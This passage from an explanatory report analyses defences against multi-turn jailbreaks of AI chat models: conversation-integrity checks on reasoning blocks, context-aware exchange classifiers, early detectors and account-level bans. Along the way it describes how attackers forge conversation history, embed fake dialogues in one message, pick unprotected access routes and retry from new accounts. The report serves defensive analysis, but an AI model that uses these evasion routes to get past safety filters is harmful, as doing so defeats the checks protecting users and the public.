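Anthropic introduced the check to hinder distillation, which is copying a model by training another on its outputs. According to the company, users could get Claude to reveal its encrypted reasoning by editing the conversation before a thinking block. Anthropic doesn't present the check as a defence against jailbreaks, and no published test appears to have measured its effect on them.

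The check on Claude's reasoning blocks may still hinder some false-history attacks, because a client that rewrites an earlier answer can lose the reasoning that follows. But it doesn't directly cover the assistant's visible messages. Passing the check means that Claude wrote the reasoning and that nothing before it has changed, which is a narrower guarantee than a signature on every reply.

The encryption does protect against false reasoning when thinking blocks come back with the readable text left out, as they do from many newer Claude models. If a client writes its own text in that space, Anthropic ignores it and restores the original from the encrypted copy. DeepSeek's interface, by contrast, let Brůna and colleagues write directly into the model's reasoning.

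#### Costs for developers

Applications that edit a conversation's history for legitimate reasons can now produce errors. Some summarise old turns to save space, insert reminders partway through, or change the available tools as a task progresses. Anthropic has built substitutes for some of these edits, including a way to summarise older turns on its servers while keeping recent ones word for word. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many providers' models, tells customers moving to Claude Fable 5.1 to replace reminders inserted at each turn with temporary system messages.

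Removing the affected blocks avoids the error, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the amount of text Claude generates, and therefore the bill. It recommends removing them only until the developer has updated the software.

Deleting private information is also harder. According to the developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, developers who remove a password or personal data from a conversation should delete every thinking block after the point where that information first appeared. If a customer's address first appears in the second turn of a 30-turn conversation, removing it means deleting nearly all of Claude's reasoning from that conversation.

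Anthropic has introduced the check in stages. It applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November 2026. On four other models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic finds the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts.

### How OpenAI and Google handle reasoning

OpenAI also returns encrypted reasoning when the client stores the conversation, and tells developers to send back everything the model produced. If OpenAI stores the conversation, the developer can instead refer to the earlier response by its identifier. OpenAI presents both as ways to preserve the model's reasoning between turns. Its guide doesn't describe an equivalent of Anthropic's check that earlier messages are unaltered.

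Google attaches thought signatures, which are encrypted representations of the model's reasoning, to some outputs of its Gemini models. Google's *Thought signatures* explains that Gemini 3 models require these signatures for function calls, which are requests for the developer's software to do something. Suppose a user asks Gemini to check a flight and book a taxi if it is late. The model first requests the flight status. The developer's software must then send back the result with the signature from that request, or the API returns an error.

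Google requires signatures only for function calls in the current turn. It recommends returning them with ordinary text too, but doesn't strictly enforce this. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes the stricter validation as a way to improve function-calling performance. A signature designed for that purpose can help the model continue a task, but it isn't meant to prove that the whole conversation is genuine.

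### Different routes to the same model

Developers can reach Claude through Anthropic's API, cloud companies, or other businesses that build on those services, and each route may support different protections. Message threads, for example, were available on four of these routes when the beta began. OpenAI's two main text interfaces also differ. According to OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*, the older one requires the developer to manage the conversation, while the newer one can store it.

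The refusal of prefills seems more consistent. A customer of the data company Databricks (cormierjohn, in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*) reported the same error when using Claude Opus 4.7 through Databricks, and the Antigravity sessions reached Claude through Google's cloud. These are only two reports, but they suggest that the check is part of the service that runs the model, not just part of Anthropic's own API.

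Uneven support matters most when attackers can choose their route to a model. If nine routes check the record and a tenth doesn't, they can use the tenth. A visitor to a particular website can't choose, so their chances of success depend on the route and settings the site's developer picked.

Two research teams could send the same edited conversation to the same Claude model on the same day and get different results because one team opened its account in July and the other in September. A study that reports only the model's name therefore leaves out information needed to repeat it.

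### Why genuine conversations pass

These protections for the conversation record all check where the messages came from, so they can't stop gradual escalation, in which every message is genuine. The signature will match, and a conversation stored on the server will be accurate. To stop this attack, the provider has to judge what the messages mean.

Protecting the record does not fully stop even false history, because an attacker can still write an imitation dialogue inside a user message, which a signature would correctly identify as the user's. In *ContextualJailbreak*'s tests on open models, that format produced far fewer of the most harmful answers than separate messages did, but it still worked often. An attacker facing signatures would also develop the dialogue for a single message from the start, so signatures would probably help less than those tests suggest.

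### Filters that judge a reply in context

A filter can catch both false history and gradual escalation, because harmful content is harmful whoever wrote the earlier turns. To do this well, it may need to read the reply together with the earlier messages, because a reply such as "use twice as much of the second one" could be about flour or an explosive.

Anthropic's first published system of this kind used separate classifiers, which are models trained to recognise forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of jailbreak attempts by human testers but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. An updated version performed similarly on artificial tests and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

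That system judged replies in isolation, which left weaknesses that attackers could use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) introduced an exchange classifier, which evaluates each reply in its full conversational context. Running a large classifier on every exchange is expensive, so the researchers added a cheaper first stage. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange and passes on a fraction *p* to a second stage costing *c*₂, the average cost is

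*c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂.

The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside Claude as it writes. Claude has already calculated those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. According to a United Nations University summary, about 5.5% of exchanges go to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

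*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four versions of the system. The table shows their computing costs relative to the previous generation, the share of real traffic they refused, and how often human testers found a high-risk weakness:

| System | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused | High-risk weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
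| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Reading the context took 50% more compute but roughly halved the refusals. The final system uses about 1/43 as much compute as the exchange classifier alone, but refuses slightly more often. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% in compute.

The final system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% the table lists for the previous generation. The researchers also compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, but that comparison is less fair and makes the improvement look more than sevenfold. Some of the refused exchanges were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the rate of false alarms should be lower than 0.05%.

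The evidence that the final system is harder to jailbreak is weaker than it looks in the last column. Its rate of 5.1 per million corresponds to one weakness in about 198,000 attempts. With only one event, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 28 per million, which includes the rates of all the other versions. The reduction in computation is much better established than the differences in security between versions.

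Context can also make a filter less accurate, as it did with Bullwinkel and colleagues' classifier, which was trained only on single requests. An exchange classifier is built to judge replies in conversation, which may explain why context helped in the other study. Adding the conversation history to an existing single-message filter may therefore not be enough.

#### When a filter stops a conversation

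A filter that checks the whole conversation will check the offending text again at the next turn. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic told developers to remove or change the refused turn before continuing, because otherwise the refusals would persist. After a false alarm, a user who asks something else may therefore stay blocked until the software edits the conversation.

Removing the last turn shouldn't break Anthropic's check on reasoning, since no later reasoning depends on that turn. But Crescendo's software also removes the last turn after a refusal. A provider that wants to let ordinary users recover from a refusal this way, and still notice repeated attempts, has to count refusals separately from the conversation record.

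In September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for refusals that arrive before any output in three categories, one of them biology, where it measures few false positives. It still doesn't charge for such refusals in other categories. Anthropic published no false-positive rates, but the distinction suggests that false positives are more common in some subjects than others.

### How false alarms add up

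A false alarm rate that sounds tiny for one turn can be noticeable over a conversation. If a filter wrongly flags a fraction *f* of turns and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* turns is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

At a rate of 0.1% per turn, the chance of at least one mistaken refusal in 20 turns is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. It would be about 1% at the final system's rate of 0.05%, which treats every refusal as a mistake, and about 7% at a rate of 0.38%.

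False alarms are unlikely to be independent. A nurse asking about overdoses may set off the filter repeatedly, while someone planning a holiday may never do so. If the filter flagged every turn of some conversations and no turns of the rest, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per turn would affect only 0.1% of 20-turn conversations, but it would make those unusable. A low average rate could therefore hide a very bad experience for a small group of users.

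Attacks are also rare compared with ordinary use. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and the filter catches every attack but wrongly flags 2% of other conversations. In 10,000 conversations, it would raise one correct alarm and about 200 false ones. If a provider banned people after a single alarm, nearly all of those banned would not have attempted an attack.

### Detecting an attack from the user's messages alone

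A filter that checks the model's reply may act after some of the text has reached the user. Checking the user's messages before the model answers would avoid this. Early checking matters more when a reply can trigger an action that is hard to undo, such as a call to another company's system. Sheta and colleagues' detector, described earlier, works at this early stage. It is called gradient-based because it relies on how training the model to comply would change the weights.

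Sheta and colleagues first tested the detector on 537 jailbreaks written by people and 183 harmless conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, about subjects such as cooking and travel. Scoring three consecutive user messages at a time, the detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless conversation 98% of the time. When they replaced the artificial conversations with 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, the figure fell to 76%.

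The detector would perform worse in practice than that drop suggests. It raises an alarm when a conversation scores above a set threshold. The threshold that worked best on the artificial conversations wrongly flagged 8.7% of them, but it flagged 90.9% of the real ones, or roughly 1,800 of the 2,000. A company that had tuned the detector on artificial chats would have blocked nearly all its customers' conversations.

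Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak attempts or role-play that resembled them, so a few of those alarms may have been justified. The artificial conversations were also shorter, mostly only two turns long. The detector uses the highest score from any part of a conversation, so a longer conversation has more chances to cross the threshold. The study doesn't separate the effect of length from that of subject matter, but either would be a problem in real use.

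With a threshold chosen for real conversations, the best version of the detector, which scored each message separately, caught 50.8% of the human-written attacks. It also wrongly flagged 10% of harmless conversations, far too many for a commercial service. Scoring all the user's messages together caught only 32.0% at the same false alarm rate. Sheta and colleagues think the harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. They tried three ways to correct this, including subtracting the effect of the earlier context, but none improved on the basic detector.

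Dilution can't be the only cause, because on Qwen2.5 7B the detector did slightly better when it read all the messages together, though it was close to chance either way. A threshold set on Llama flagged 39% to 83% of harmless conversations on Qwen, depending on how many messages the detector read at once, so a provider would have to recalibrate the detector for each new model.

The study also ran Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on the user's messages alone. It rated successful Crescendo conversations as riskier than ordinary ones only about 15% of the time, much worse than guessing. Llama Guard normally reads the model's replies as well, so this isn't a fair test of how well it works in practice. The result still suggests that a successful escalation can leave very little evidence in the user's messages, which is a good reason to use a filter that also reads the replies.

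### Linking conversations to accounts

Moderation that checks each session separately will miss a harmful aim that someone spreads over several sessions. A provider can address this by recording alarms against an account and restricting the account if the alarms continue.

When a business resells access to a model, the provider may see only the business's account. Anthropic has long let developers attach an identifier for each end user, which it may use to detect abuse. It tells developers to use a meaningless code and leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers. In October 2026 it added user profiles, which identify the end customer responsible for each request. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer instead of the whole business, and the business can check whether Anthropic has done so.

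Counting alarms per account helps against attacks that rely on retries. Suppose that a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges and catches only 20% of an attacker's attempts, and that the provider restricts an account after three alarms. If the alarms are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 79% chance of being restricted, while an ordinary user has a 1.4% chance over 1,000 exchanges. Restricting accounts after the first alarm would catch 99% of such attackers but also restrict 39% of those ordinary users.

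These figures are invented, and in practice false alarms tend to affect the same users repeatedly. A toxicologist could trigger three alarms much sooner than the average user, so a provider would need a way to appeal or a separate approval process for such work. Anthropic already restricts its Mythos models to organisations it has verified, for purposes such as cybersecurity research.

Reviewing past conversations also requires keeping them. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 unless it expressly permits an exception. That rules the models out for some customers who can't let another company keep their data.

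Attackers can respond to a ban by opening more accounts. According to Anthropic, distillation campaigns already use thousands of fake ones. The company now prevents most of its newest models from reading a thinking block that came from an unconnected account, which makes it harder for a banned attacker to continue from another account. But an attacker whose jailbreak needs only a few messages can start again, so the value of a ban depends largely on how difficult the provider makes it to open another account.
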